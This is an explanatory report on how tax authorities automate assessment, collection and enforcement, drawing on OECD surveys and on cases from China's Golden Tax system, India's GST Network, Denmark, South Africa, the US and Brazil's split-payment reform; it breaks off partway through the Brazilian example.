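# Automating tax assessment, collection and enforcement

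## How does a state collect tax, and why does it need officials?

To collect tax, a state has to find out who owes it money and how much, and then get them to pay. In most countries a single national tax authority does this for nearly all taxes on income and sales. Its staff once did most of the work on paper. Clerks copied figures from returns, and inspectors chose by hand which accounts to examine. Software now does much of this work. Many authorities receive invoices as firms issue them, fill in people's returns, and take overdue tax from bank accounts by electronic order.

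The best comparative figures come from *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), a survey of 58 national tax authorities by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. On average, these authorities collect 63% of their governments' revenue. The figures run to 2023, and the OECD's data page still used this edition in June 2026. Value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, makes up 30% of what the authorities collect and personal income tax about 26%, according to the survey's revenue chapter, *Responsibilities and revenue collections* (2025). Corporate income tax makes up another 19%.

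### From registration to punishment

Tax collection starts with registration, when the tax authority gives a person or firm an identity to which it can attach every later record. Taxpayers can register online in 98% of the surveyed countries. Often another part of government starts the process. For example, the OECD says that registering a new company or a child's birth can also register the company or child for tax.

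The next step is reporting. The taxpayer files a return, which is a statement of income or sales for the period, and employers, banks and others may send in their own figures about the same person. Assessment means working out the tax owed. Under self-assessment, the taxpayer calculates the tax and the authority may check it later. In other systems, the authority calculates it and sends a bill. Remittance means paying the tax to the authority, usually by bank transfer, and the firm that makes the transfer is often paying someone else's tax.

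Officials have more to do after this because some people don't report truthfully or pay on time. Taxpayers in the surveyed countries failed to file more than 130 million returns on time in 2023, according to the OECD's chapter on debt, *Collection* (2025).

Auditors check returns that may be false or incomplete by comparing them with other records, asking for the books and sometimes visiting the premises. Debt collectors pursue overdue tax. They phone the taxpayer, agree instalments and, if that fails, use legal powers to take money or property. At the end of fiscal year 2023, overdue tax, including interest and penalties, stood at about EUR 2.7 trillion, of which the authorities considered only about EUR 990 billion collectable. The rest was in dispute, could no longer legally be recovered, or was owed by debtors who had nothing to take.

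In all 58 countries, a taxpayer who thinks the bill is wrong can appeal. The International Monetary Fund's manual *Good Practices for Tax Administration Management of Domestic Tax Disputes* sets out the usual order, in which the authority reviews its own decision, then a tribunal hears the case, then a court. Serious fraud leads to criminal investigation, which in many countries is handled outside the tax authority. About 43% of authorities direct and conduct these investigations themselves, 26% conduct them under the direction of another body, such as the public prosecutor, and in 47% of countries an outside agency investigates. The figures overlap because a few countries use more than one arrangement, depending on the offence. Tax collection therefore also depends on police, prosecutors and judges who work outside the tax authority.

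### Withholding and third-party reporting

Most income tax is withheld, meaning that whoever pays the income deducts the tax first. An employee who earns 3,000 a month and owes 600 receives 2,400, and the employer sends the 600 to the authority. Tax is withheld from wages in 93% of the surveyed countries. In the 27 countries with a complete data series, third parties withheld on average 87% of personal income tax in 2022. The figure for 2023 is 78.5%, but the OECD had changed its question, and it warns that some countries' answers changed in ways it did not expect.

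Under withholding, one employer may remit tax for thousands of workers, so the tax authority can supervise the employer and mostly leave the workers alone. The employer also has little to gain from cheating, since the money belongs to either the worker or the state. However, a firm that is short of cash may keep the tax it withheld.

The pattern of unpaid debt fits this. At the end of 2023, arrears averaged about 7% of collections for tax withheld by employers, 15% for personal income tax, 20% for corporate income tax and 23% for VAT. A few countries with very large arrears raise these averages. The medians are roughly half as large, but employer-withheld tax is still lowest, at 2%. Withholding may not explain the whole gap, because VAT and corporate tax debts are owed by businesses, some of which fail.

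In third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer sends the tax authority information about the taxpayer's income but does not collect any tax. For example, a bank reports the interest it has paid a customer, or a payment company reports a shop's card takings, and the authority compares this with what the taxpayer declared. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) lists other sources of such data, including customers, licensing agencies, foreign tax authorities and cash registers that transmit each sale. When households pay a plumber in cash, there is no such record, so the authority has to rely on what the plumber declares unless someone investigates.

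### How VAT makes buyers want invoices

VAT applies to each sale along a chain of firms, and each firm deducts the tax it paid on its purchases, a deduction called the input tax credit. Suppose the rate is 20%. A sawmill sells timber to a furniture maker, who sells tables to a shop, which sells them to households. For simplicity, assume the sawmill buys nothing taxable.

| Firm | Price before tax | VAT charged to the buyer | Credit for VAT on purchases | VAT remitted |
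|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Furniture maker | 250 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Shop | 400 | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The state receives 20 + 30 + 30 = 80, which is 20% of the final price of 400. Households bear the whole tax, but three firms each send part of it to the state.

Suppose the sawmill offers to sell the timber for 100 in cash, with no invoice and no tax. The sawmill no longer has to remit 20, but without an invoice the furniture maker has no credit and must remit 50 instead of 30. The maker pays 20 less for the timber and 20 more to the tax office, so the two firms together save no VAT, and the maker has taken on some risk. They might still do it if the maker also meant to hide the tables. A buyer who pays the tax in the price needs an invoice to claim the credit, so the buyer insists on one, and the invoice records the seller's sale.

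Buyers can also claim credits with false invoices. If a shell company sells the furniture maker an invoice for timber that never existed and then disappears, the maker deducts 20 that nobody has paid. To prevent this, Israel's tax authority now requires its approval for invoices above a set value, and a buyer loses the deduction if such an invoice lacks an approval number. The authority reports that it identified false invoices worth about NIS 30 billion in 2024, and it estimated that this saved about NIS 6 billion in VAT.

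The chain is also weak at the final sale, because households claim no credits. A customer who buys a table for cash at a discount therefore has no reason to ask for an invoice. If the shop leaves the sale off its books, it never declares the 80 of tax due. The state still keeps the 50 that the sawmill and the furniture maker remitted, unless the shop claims its credit of 50 against the tax on other sales.

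### Why do people pay?

Economists usually start from Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's model in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), which applied the economics of crime to tax. In his later review of the field, *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo describes the decision to evade as a choice under uncertainty by someone who dislikes risk.

The taxpayer earns an income W and declares some part of it, X. The tax rate is t. With probability p the authority audits the return and discovers the truth, and it then charges a penalty at rate π on the hidden amount, where π is higher than t. The two possible outcomes are:

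- No audit: the taxpayer keeps W − tX.
- Audit: the taxpayer keeps W − tX − π(W − X).

The taxpayer chooses X to maximise expected utility across the two outcomes. Hiding at least some income therefore pays whenever p × π, the chance of detection times the penalty rate, is less than the tax rate t. Suppose the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. Hiding 1,000 of income saves 300 in tax, and detection costs 600, so with a one-in-ten chance of an audit the expected cost is 60. The evader can expect to gain until the chance of detection reaches one half. Dislike of risk does not change that threshold, because hiding the first small sum involves almost no risk, but it does limit how much a person hides.

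The model represents officials only through p and π. Both numbers are zero, regardless of the law, unless someone finds the hidden income and collects the penalty. A government could in principle employ fewer auditors and set harsher penalties, but it would still need a way to collect those penalties.

The model seems to predict too much cheating. No tax authority audits close to half of its taxpayers, yet most people pay most of what they owe. Part of the explanation is that p, the chance of detection, differs from the audit rate. When an employer has already reported a salary, a computer can spot a false figure without an audit, so p is close to one. This explains compliance on wages quite well, but it does less to explain why a self-employed person with cash income declares much of it.

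Margaret Levi, a political scientist, gave a different explanation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her theory of "predatory rule", rulers seek revenue for their own ends but work within limits, as Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu (2022) explain in a review of the book. One limit is the cost of enforcement. Watching every taxpayer and forcing them to pay would use up much of the revenue, so rulers do better if most people pay without being chased.

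People pay tax because they believe that others are paying too and that the state is keeping its side of the bargain. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but the state can punish them if they refuse. Punishment also reassures willing taxpayers that they are not paying for everybody else. The OECD says visible audits both deter evasion and support the belief that the system is fair.

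The two accounts differ most when a government breaks its promises but its auditors stay as good as before. In the deterrence model, compliance doesn't change, because p and π are the same. On Levi's account, people start to withhold tax. Survey evidence partly supports her account. Levi's *Legitimating beliefs* reports that in a range of African countries, people were more willing to defer to the tax authority where government was more effective and where they thought it fair. But the survey measured a sense of obligation, and people who feel obliged to pay do not always pay. Levi (2019) also distinguishes trustworthiness from legitimacy, since a government can be trustworthy in delivering services and still lack legitimacy in its citizens' eyes.

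### How many officials, and how much software?

The surveyed tax authorities employed more than 1.7 million people in 2023. The OECD's *Budget and workforce* (2025) breaks down these employees' work for the 37 countries with data for both 2014 and 2023.

| Work | Share of staff, 2014 (%) | Share of staff, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, services, processing of returns and payments | 31.5 | 30.5 |
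| Audit, investigation and other checks | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Debt collection | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Disputes | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Everything else | 22.7 | 25.3 |

Tax authorities spend about 0.65% of what they collect, down from 0.88% in 2014. Efficiency does not explain all of this fall, since inflation or a higher tax rate would also lower the percentage. Nearly three-quarters of authorities' operating budgets goes on salaries. Staff numbers fell in about 60% of authorities over the decade, and the average official now serves about 2,600 residents, up from 2,300.

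Over much the same period, the share of authorities using artificial intelligence rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, when another 24% were preparing to use it. Of the authorities that answered the question in 2024, 74% reported using it to detect evasion and fraud, and 64% to assess risk. These are yes-or-no answers, so an authority with one small fraud model counts the same as one that picks most of its audits by machine. The division of labour has barely changed. Nearly three in ten staff still work on audit, even though audits directly bring in only a small part of revenue. The OECD describes AI as taking over repetitive work and leaving staff the cases that need judgement.

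Rulers have always needed other people to collect their taxes, whether the private contractors of republican Rome or the salaried officials of a modern state. Those people can strike, resign, take bribes or quietly stop looking for unpaid tax, and a ruler who loses their cooperation may soon be unable to pay the army. This has given officials some leverage over whoever governs, including anyone who takes power by force, but automation may remove it. If software can assess the tax, employers and banks can remit it, and an electronic order can empty the account of anyone who doesn't pay, a small group might be able to keep collecting revenue without the officials' consent. Whether it could depends on how much of the process runs without officials and whether taxpayers keep paying.

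## How do electronic invoices let a tax authority see each sale?

The seller and the buyer each keep a copy of a paper invoice. VAT gives the buyer a reason to ask for the invoice, but the tax authority can rely on it only after someone compares the two copies. Auditors used to do this by noting down a firm's purchases and then looking for the same sales in its suppliers' books. Under an e-invoicing mandate, firms must issue invoices as structured data, a file with a labelled field for each fact, and the authority receives the file. It can then compare millions of sales without visiting anyone.

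In 2023, 46.6% of the tax authorities in the OECD's survey required at least some taxpayers to use e-invoices that send data to the authority. Slightly more, 53.4%, received data from devices that record sales, mainly cash registers. In 61% of those countries the devices transmitted the data automatically, and in 42% the authority had to ask for it (a few countries did both).

### One invoice through a clearance system

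Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example sells tables to the shop for 250 plus 50 in VAT. Their country uses clearance, so the invoice is valid only once the tax authority's system has approved it.

1. The maker's accounting software writes a file with both firms' tax numbers, the date, the invoice number, a description of the goods, the quantity, the price and the tax. It sends this to the authority's platform.
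2. The platform checks the file. Are all the fields there? Are both firms registered? Is 50 really 20% of 250? Has the maker used this invoice number before?
3. If a check fails, the platform returns an error and the maker has to correct the file. If the checks succeed, the platform returns a unique number or a signed code, often in the form of a QR code.
4. The shop receives the invoice and can look up the code, without which it cannot claim its credit of 50.
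5. When the tax for the month falls due, the platform has the 50 on record as tax that the maker owes and as credit that the shop may claim.

Clearance usually takes seconds and involves no official. With paper invoices, a maker could declare a sale of 100 while the shop that bought the goods claimed credit on a purchase of 250, and the false figure went undetected until an auditor saw both sets of books. With clearance, the sale and the purchase are both recorded from the same electronic invoice.

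Some platforms also check for signs of fraud. In China, the system can immediately block an invoice from a shell company or from a firm whose purchases don't fit its sales, according to China Briefing, a publication of the advisory firm Dezan Shira & Associates.

Other countries let the firm issue the invoice first and report it afterwards. Since 2017, Spain has given its larger firms four working days to send in the details. By then the buyer holds a valid invoice. If the seller was a shell company, the authority's software may detect within days that it never bought anything to sell, but the buyer may have claimed the credit and the seller may have vanished, leaving officials with a debt to recover. Clearance lets the authority refuse the invoice before anyone can use it.

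If a clearance platform fails, firms may be unable to issue lawful invoices unless the law gives them an offline procedure. Firms in a reporting system can keep trading and send the data when the platform recovers.

### China's Golden Tax project, 1994 to 2022

When China introduced VAT on all goods in 1994, invoices were handwritten. *Technological Adoption and Taxation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how firms took their records to the local tax office each month, where officials calculated the tax. To verify a purchase, an official had to find the matching receipt from another firm, which was slow and sometimes impossible. A firm could raise its deductions by changing a handwritten figure.

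Within months the government began a pilot in 50 cities and named it the Golden Tax Project. Typists at the tax office entered the invoices into a central database, so an auditor could look up an invoice by its number instead of searching for the other copy. Sales above one million yuan needed a computer-generated invoice, which entered the database automatically. Some shops also had to install cash registers that kept a permanent record.

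The pilot cities processed 380 million invoices, but the typists made mistakes, and a firm could still invent purchases from a supplier outside the 50 cities. The government had given up the pilot by the end of 1996.

Phase two dealt with both problems. A national database began operating on 1 July 2001, and the government banned handwritten invoices for sales above 100,000 yuan in 2001, for sales above 10,000 yuan in 2002, and for all sales by January 2003. Each new invoice carried an encrypted code, which went to the database at the time of the sale, so tax office staff didn't have to type anything. A forger would have to invent a code, which the database would not contain.

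Officials identified 11,952 suspect invoices in January 2001 (0.22% of invoices) and 1,475 in December (0.02%). These counts cover only the fraud that officials could detect, and some firms may have switched to fraud that came with a valid code, so they are weaker evidence that fraud fell than they look. But Fan and colleagues also found, in separate data on large manufacturers, that phase two raised VAT payments by reducing inflated deductions. The number of tax officials stayed about the same.

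In 2013 the third phase extended the project from VAT to every tax, on one national platform. It was running in Beijing and Shanghai first and was expected to cover the rest of the country by the end of 2016, according to an article on Mondaq. In 2016 China also replaced its old tax on services with VAT, which brought millions more firms into the invoice chain. According to International Tax Review's *China tax*, this reform "would have been inconceivable" without real-time collection and cross-checking of invoices.

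The fourth phase goes beyond tax records. Li and Wu's *Audits, compliance in phase four of 'golden tax' reform* dates its start to instructions that the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2021, with completion due in 2025. Pilots followed in 2022 in six regions, including Guangdong and Chongqing. The official slogan changed from managing tax through invoices to managing tax through data. China Briefing's *China's Golden Tax System Phase IV* expected the authority to eventually have an accurate data profile of every enterprise and individual taxpayer.

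Bloomberg Government's *How AI Powers China's Golden Tax System, Audits, Transfer Pricing* (2026) gives the most detailed list of this data. It includes customs declarations, foreign exchange records, social insurance contributions, business registrations, and electricity and water use. It also includes companies' ledgers, stock levels, payrolls and bank flows, and even the personal accounts of key staff. An auditor can therefore check whether a factory used enough electricity to produce the output it reports. Glenn DeSouza, who wrote the article and advises companies on tax at the law firm Dentons, describes how far the system can reach. It is harder to know how much of this data arrives promptly and in usable form from every province and every firm.

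### The fully digital invoice

Until recently, a Chinese firm needed a special device to issue VAT invoices and had to obtain a supply of invoice numbers from the tax office. The fully digital invoice removes both requirements. The firm logs in to the national platform or connects its own software to it, and the platform assigns a number as the firm issues each invoice. The platform also limits how much each firm may invoice in a month, and adjusts that limit as the firm's record changes.

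China introduced these electronic invoices nationwide in December 2024, after trials in selected provinces. Ding (2026) explains in *China Trends and Developments* that they automatically send specified information to the tax authority. They also cover air itineraries, railway tickets and second-hand car sales, according to Fiscal Requirements' *General information*, which describes the new form as optional at its launch. By July 2026 several regions had stopped issuing paper invoices altogether, according to Thomson Reuters' *Regulatory updates*.

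Chinese firms issued 19 billion electronic invoices in 2025, worth more than 440 trillion yuan. These made up 91% of all invoices and 98% of their value, according to official figures reported in *China Issued Over USD63.8 Trillion in E-Invoices Last Year* (Chen, 2026). Their total value is about three times China's GDP because every sale along a supply chain has its own invoice. The figures imply that the remaining invoices averaged under 5,000 yuan, compared with about 23,000 for electronic ones.

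However, 98% is a share of invoices, so it leaves out sales made without one. The authority could receive every invoice in the country and still miss a good part of what shops and restaurants sell.

E-invoice data has uses besides collecting tax. The OECD describes a model that China's tax authority built from this data to track the economy by region and industry. The authority writes more than ten thousand analytical reports a year, some of which help local governments see which industries their tax comes from.

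### Online sellers and petrol stations

Someone who buys a phone case online has no credit to claim and rarely asks for an invoice, but the platform has a record of the order. Since June 2025, a State Council decree has required platforms to share such records with the tax authority. Every quarter, they report their sellers' identities and revenue. The first reports, in October 2025, covered the third quarter. Bloomberg Government reports that documents from local tax bureaus describe data on orders, sales and the virtual gifts that viewers send to livestreamers.

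More than 8,000 platforms were complying by the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Fiscal compliance efforts stepped up* (2026), and about 8,200, including foreign ones, reported in the first quarter of 2026. Officials compare the platforms' reports with what the sellers declared. A seller who declared too little first receives a reminder, and China Briefing reports that formal enforcement follows only if the seller ignores it. The tax authority says that many sellers have corrected their returns, but it has not shown how much tax that brought in.

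Many small online shops buy their stock from wholesalers without an invoice. Once the tax authority knows what a shop sold, it may ask where the goods came from, and the shop may have no documents for purchases it wants to deduct. Reports about the last sale in a supply chain can therefore put pressure on suppliers further back.

Petrol stations are harder to monitor, because drivers pay in several ways at the pump and no outside platform records all the sales. Prosecutors handled 1,881 cases over tax violations in refined oil between September 2025 and mid-June 2026 and helped recover nearly 4.85 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *SPP targets refined oil tax evasion* (2026). In June 2026 the tax authority ordered every retail station to issue a digital invoice as soon as a sale is complete, which Caixin's *China Targets Gas Station Tax Evasion With Instant Digital Invoicing* (2026)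 called "a major escalation" in digital enforcement.

The order took effect on 1 November, as 王 (2026) confirmed nine days later in the *People's Daily* article *成品油零售加油站全面推广“交易即开票” 消费者加油有何新变化*. When a driver pays, the station's system sends the details to the tax authority's platform and issues an invoice without anyone typing it in. The rule covers cash and fuel cards as well as payment apps. A tax official in Changchun said station staff had reported that an invoice now takes less than five seconds, down from three to five minutes. It is too early for evidence of the effect on revenue.

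The order still depends on the station recording the sale. If the driver scans a QR code that belongs to the manager's cousin, the money never passes through the station's account and the system has no payment to invoice. *成品油零售将全面推广“交易即开票”* (刘, 2026), a Xinhua summary of the tax authority's announcement, reports a fine of up to 10,000 yuan for taking payment through a code that isn't the station's own, on top of any unpaid tax. To enforce this, someone has to catch the station doing it, perhaps by buying petrol there.

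Some car parks, online games and supermarkets already used instant invoices, and Li Xuhong of the Beijing National Accounting Institute told 央广网 that the method could spread to other kinds of retail (*告别“先加油后开票”*, 2026).

### India's GST Network

India replaced a complicated set of central and state taxes with the goods and services tax (GST) in July 2017 and built one computer system for the whole country. The GST Network, a company jointly owned by the central and state governments, runs the portal where firms register, report sales, claim credits and pay. The number of registered taxpayers rose from about 6 million in 2017 to 17 million in September 2026, by which time the system had processed 30.5 billion invoice uploads, according to IANS's *57th GST Council addresses concerns across registration, returns, refunds, input tax credit* (2026).

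E-invoicing began in October 2020, three years after the tax, and at first covered firms with annual turnover above 5 billion rupees. The government lowered this threshold in steps to 50 million rupees (somewhat over half a million US dollars) in August 2023. Firms above the threshold must register their invoices to other businesses on an official portal, but some sectors, such as banking and insurance, are exempt.

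The portal gives each invoice a 64-character registration number. It computes this number, called a hash, from the supplier's tax number, the financial year, the type of document and the supplier's own invoice number. The same details always produce the same hash, so if a supplier tries to register an invoice twice, the portal finds that it already has the number and rejects the duplicate. The hash doesn't cover the price or the goods, so the portal also adds a digital signature and a QR code, which let a buyer or an inspector detect later changes.

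India's tax authority may learn of a sale weeks after it happens. Since April 2025, firms with a turnover of at least 100 million rupees have had 30 days from the invoice date to register an invoice. Firms below the e-invoicing threshold list their sales to other businesses in periodic returns. Firms report most sales to consumers only as totals.

The network checks credits by matching suppliers' returns with buyers' returns. A monthly filer reports its sales by the 11th of the next month, in a return that the portal has partly filled in from the filer's e-invoices. On the 14th, the portal gives each buyer a statement of the credits that its suppliers' returns support. The buyer then files a summary return and pays the balance, normally by the 20th. Since January 2022, a buyer can claim a credit only if the supplier has reported the invoice.

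Under the original 2017 plan, buyers would file their own lists of purchases, and the portal would compare them with the suppliers' lists. Firms struggled with the paperwork, and the government suspended the buyers' return within months. The current system is simpler because the portal fills in both sides from the supplier's report. Since October 2024, buyers have been able to accept or reject each invoice on the portal.

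A buyer can lose the credit even when everything matches, because Indian law also requires the supplier to have paid the tax. This gives firms a strong reason to avoid suppliers who cheat, but a buyer cannot make a supplier pay and may not learn of the failure for months. In October 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, acknowledged that genuine taxpayers had lost credits because of their suppliers' failures, according to Business Today's *GST Council shields genuine taxpayers from ITC loss* (2026). The GST Council, where the central and state governments agree on the rules, has asked a committee for a way to protect a buyer who holds a proper invoice, has received the goods and has paid in full. The committee has three months to report, according to The Pioneer's *GST Council eases norms, scraps arrest powers* (2026).

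India also tracks the goods. Before a consignment worth more than 50,000 rupees sets off, the seller, buyer or haulier generally has to obtain an e-way bill from the government's portal. The bill describes the goods and the invoice and gives the vehicle's number. For ordinary cargo it is valid for one day per 200 kilometres of the journey, which makes it harder to reuse for several loads. Officers can stop a lorry, look up the bill and compare it with the load. By the end of September 2026 the system had processed more than 8.3 billion e-way bills, far more than officers could check on the road.

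India has moved more cautiously on sales to consumers. In September 2024 the Council recommended a pilot of e-invoices for these sales, according to PIB (2024), the government's press office. A voluntary scheme was then planned from April 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *GST Officers Told To Widen Taxpayer Base, Boost Cash Collections* (2026), but shops that hide cash sales are unlikely to join it.

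### Brazil, Italy and the European Union

Brazil started earlier than India and Italy, and its system also links the invoice to the movement of goods. Italy's platform checks the invoice and delivers it to the buyer. The European Union's reform package, VAT in the Digital Age, sets common rules for trade between member countries.

| System | Sales covered | How the authority gets the data | Timetable |
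|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Sales of goods | A state tax department normally authorises the invoice before the goods leave, and a printed summary with a 44-digit key travels with them | First invoices in 2006, compulsory in stages from 2008 |
| Italy | Nearly all domestic invoices, including those to consumers | A national exchange checks each invoice and passes it to the buyer | Suppliers to government from 2014, most private business from 2019, the smallest traders by 2024 |
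| EU, VAT in the Digital Age | Sales between businesses in different member countries | The seller issues an e-invoice within ten days and reports its data to the national authority | Adopted in March 2025, applies from July 2030, existing national systems to align by 2035 |

The EU is starting with cross-border sales because a firm that sells to a business in another member country charges no VAT, which breaks the VAT chain. A fraudster can therefore buy goods tax-free from abroad, sell them at home with VAT added, and disappear with the tax. Each national authority sees only its own half of the trade, and the summaries firms file today may arrive weeks later. The EU's rules require prompt reporting but not clearance, so countries can keep different systems at home if the data fits the common standard.

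### What can't the invoices show?

An invoice system relies on someone recording each sale, so if a shop leaves a cash sale off its books, the authority has nothing to match. The authority can sometimes infer missing sales from purchases. A shop that bought 100 tables and reported selling 60 should have 40 left, but someone has to check the storeroom. If the shop also bought the tables for cash, neither the purchase nor the sale leaves a record. Fan and colleagues note that Chinese firms commonly under-reported sales to consumers in the 1990s, which is why the first Golden Tax pilot included cash registers.

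The authority also can't tell from an invoice whether the goods existed. Phase two of Golden Tax made it practically impossible to forge an invoice from nothing, and by 2002 an official source in China considered evasion through fake invoices "effectively resolved". But a registered shell company can still obtain a genuine code for timber that doesn't exist. The seller's and buyer's records will match because both record the same fictitious sale. China Briefing reports that in 2026 the Chinese authorities were still campaigning against companies that exist only to issue invoices, and against exporters who invent the company, the goods and the customs declaration.

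Other data can make such a story harder to keep up. A steelworks that invoices for thousands of tonnes should have a matching electricity bill, but this check doesn't work for a company that only trades steel and needs little more than an office. An e-way bill requires a vehicle number, but a fraudster can enter the number of a real lorry that was somewhere else that day. An officer can settle the matter by opening the lorry, but services involve no shipment to inspect. China's campaign covers IT consulting, and to find out whether a consultant gave the advice on the invoice, an official has to ask to see the work and talk to the people who supposedly did it.

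## How can tax be calculated and paid without a return or an official?

An electronic invoice reports a sale to the tax authority, but someone still has to work out the tax and pay it. For wages, pensions and interest, software can do nearly all of this. Employers, pension funds and banks already report these sums, and the tax usually follows from a few rates and allowances. The taxpayer only has to confirm the result, and in some countries does not have to respond at all.

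### Pre-filled returns in Denmark

A pre-filled return is one that the tax authority completes from data it holds, for the taxpayer to confirm or correct. A Danish nurse with a salary, a savings account and a mortgage might receive one.

1. The hospital reports her salary and the tax it withheld. The bank reports the interest she earned and paid. Each report carries her personal identity number, so the authority's software can combine them.
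2. After the end of the year, the software adds up her income, subtracts the deductions it knows about and applies the tax rates. It compares the result with the tax already withheld and produces an annual assessment notice, showing a refund or a balance to pay.
3. The nurse reads the notice online. If she drives a long way to work, she may have to add a deduction for it, because nobody else reports her commute.
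4. The software checks the change as she submits it. It rejects claims that are inconsistent, highly improbable or contrary to the authority's other data, and she then has to alter the claim or contact the authority.
5. If she changes nothing, the notice stands.

According to the OECD, the checks in step 4 stop more than a million entries a year from over 500,000 taxpayers. The rejected entries differ from these taxpayers' latest assessments by a total of nearly DKK 1.1 billion (about EUR 150 million). Auditors might otherwise have had to find many of these errors one by one. Few of the blocked taxpayers contact the authority, which the OECD takes as a sign that the checks cause little trouble. But some people may have given up deductions they were entitled to.

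Almost 88% of the tax authorities in the OECD's survey pre-filled personal income tax returns in 2023, a share that hadn't changed since 2021. The figure includes authorities that fill in little more than a name and address. Among those that pre-fill, 88% enter wages and 82% pensions, but only 58% enter interest and 40% capital gains. They tend to enter deductions less often than income. For example, 42% enter donations and 26% childcare costs.

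Pre-filling is less common for businesses. Close to 40% of authorities can pre-fill VAT returns and about a quarter can pre-fill corporate income tax returns, according to the tax news service RegFollower, which summarises a 2024 survey of 54 authorities. About three in ten of those can give certain firms a return that needs no changes. China's system calculates advance payments of corporate tax for some companies, which then click to confirm.

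### Automatic assessment in South Africa

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) sends millions of people a tax bill that becomes final unless they object. In July 2026 it notified them by text message or email, and they could view the assessment online or receive it on WhatsApp. BusinessTech's *SARS announces auto assessment changes for 2026* lists employers, financial institutions, medical schemes and retirement funds among the sources of the data behind the assessments. Most recipients had until 23 October to ask for a change. SARS treated silence as agreement, as IT-Online explains.

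SARS had assessed more than 6.9 million returns in this way by 30 September 2026, 20% more than a year earlier, according to ITWeb's *SARS's expanded auto assessments pay off* (2026). Part of the growth came from 200,000 "provisional" taxpayers with simple affairs, who pay in instalments because they have income from which no employer deducts tax. SARS also paid R33 billion in refunds to 3.1 million people between 1 July and 19 October, 85% of it within 72 hours. This total doesn't separate automatic assessments from ordinary returns.

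The most recent acceptance figure comes from SARS's *Filing Season 2025 gets under way from 21 July to 20 October* (2025), which reported that taxpayers had left 99.6% of that year's automatic assessments unchanged. SARS published this on 18 July, when people still had months to object, so the final share was probably lower. In Spain, research from 2011 found that only about half of those who received a pre-filled return accepted it unchanged.

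Acceptance of a tax bill is also a poor measure of its accuracy. Taxpayers may never notice a missing deduction, and someone whose bill leaves out rental income from a spare room is legally obliged to report it but saves money by staying quiet.

Correcting an error can also take effort, because taxpayers can't edit the third-party data themselves. SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work* tells them to ask the employer, bank or fund to correct the figure and resubmit it. This moves some of the work of resolving errors from SARS staff to taxpayers and payroll offices.

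### How many American returns could the government fill in?

Americans fill in their own tax returns or pay someone to do it, although the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already receives reports of most wages, interest and dividends. In *Automatic Tax Filing*, Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022) simulated what would happen if the IRS used these reports to fill in the returns. They sampled 358,800 returns for 2019, weighted to represent all 157 million. For each one, they built a new return from the 2019 reports sent by employers, banks and others, and assumed that the family was the same as on the 2018 return.

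They measured accuracy in two ways. First, they looked for 22 situations in which the pre-filled return would almost certainly be wrong, such as a marriage, a new baby or a deduction that no third party reports, and found none in 48% of returns. Second, they calculated the tax with a computer model and compared it with the tax on the return the person actually filed. The two amounts were within $100 of each other in 42% of cases.

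The most common problem was self-employment income that didn't match the reports, which affected 17% of taxpayers. Another 11% itemised their deductions, which means that they listed expenses such as charitable gifts instead of taking a standard amount. Accuracy also varied widely by type of income:

| Income on the filed return | Returns with this income where the pre-filled figure was wrong by more than $500 (%) |
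|---|---|
| Wages | 10 |
| Pensions | 19 |
| Capital gains | 56 |
| Self-employment, rent, partnerships, unemployment benefit and other items | 76 |

Even for single people with no children and only wages, the success rate was about 80%. It was not higher partly because Goodman and colleagues treated filed returns as correct, although some contain mistakes or lies. In a separate set of random audits from 2014, auditors corrected the wages on about half of the returns that disagreed with the employer's report, usually to the employer's figure. Allowing for this would raise one of the success rates for the simplest group from 81% to 86%.

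The direction of the errors matters if silence counts as agreement. About two-thirds of the inaccurate bills were too high, typically by $1,700, and many of the people who received them would object, which would make work for officials. The bills that were too low went to people with an average income of $143,400, who would have good reason to say nothing. If the US copied South Africa's system for everyone, it could therefore lose money on high earners while spending staff time on refunds to everybody else.

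A pre-filled return would still save many people work, because most of the returns that failed the first test had only one problem. But people may not use it if they have to opt in. In a pilot that began in 2003, California posted pre-filled state returns to about 50,000 people a year, and only a fifth used them.

### Withholding by employers and platforms

In Britain most employees don't file a return, because their employers withhold almost exactly the right amount. The tax authority gives each employer a code for each worker, which the payroll software uses to work out how much pay is tax-free. The software normally recalculates the tax on the worker's total pay for the year so far, so the tax adjusts in later payslips after a pay rise or a month without work. Goodman and colleagues report that 10.2 million people or couples filed a British return in 2022, out of about 30 million who could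 have.

Britain's tax authority estimated that less than 1% of the tax due through payroll went unpaid in 2022–23, compared with 15% of the tax on income that small and medium-sized firms reported themselves. Withholding probably explains much of this difference, but the firms can also exaggerate expenses and hide cash sales.

A ride-hailing app or online marketplace can withhold tax in a similar way, because the customer's money passes through it before reaching the driver or seller. India's GST law requires online marketplaces to deduct a small percentage of their sellers' taxable sales and pay it to the government, and the sellers count this towards the tax they owe. The percentage has to be small because the marketplace knows a seller's sales but not what the seller spent on stock. Brazil's tax reform makes platforms responsible for more of the tax on their sellers' trade, and according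 to Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), they are expected to check sellers' registrations more carefully as a result. A platform can't withhold tax when a driver arranges the next trip directly with a passenger and takes cash.

### Split payment in Brazil

Under an ordinary VAT, the seller holds the tax until the next payment date and may spend it or disappear with it. Split payment separates the tax from the price when the buyer pays, so the seller never holds it.

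Brazil is building the most ambitious version, as part of a reform that replaces several older taxes with two forms of VAT. The federal one is called the CBS, and the one for states and municipalities is called the IBS. The Rio Times' *Brazil Tax Reform Complete Guide* puts their combined rate at about 26.5% by 2033. The finance ministry's presentation *Regulamentação da Reforma Tributária* works through an example at 26%, which fits the furniture trade from earlier:

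1. A furniture maker buys timber for R$100 plus R$26 in tax and pays R$126 electronically. The payment company sends R$26 to the government and R$100 to the sawmill. Since the government now has the tax, the maker gets a credit of R$26.
2. The maker sells a table to a shop for R$150 plus R$39 in tax, and the shop pays R$189.
3. The payment company asks the government's platform how much the maker still owes. The answer is 39 − 26 = R$13.
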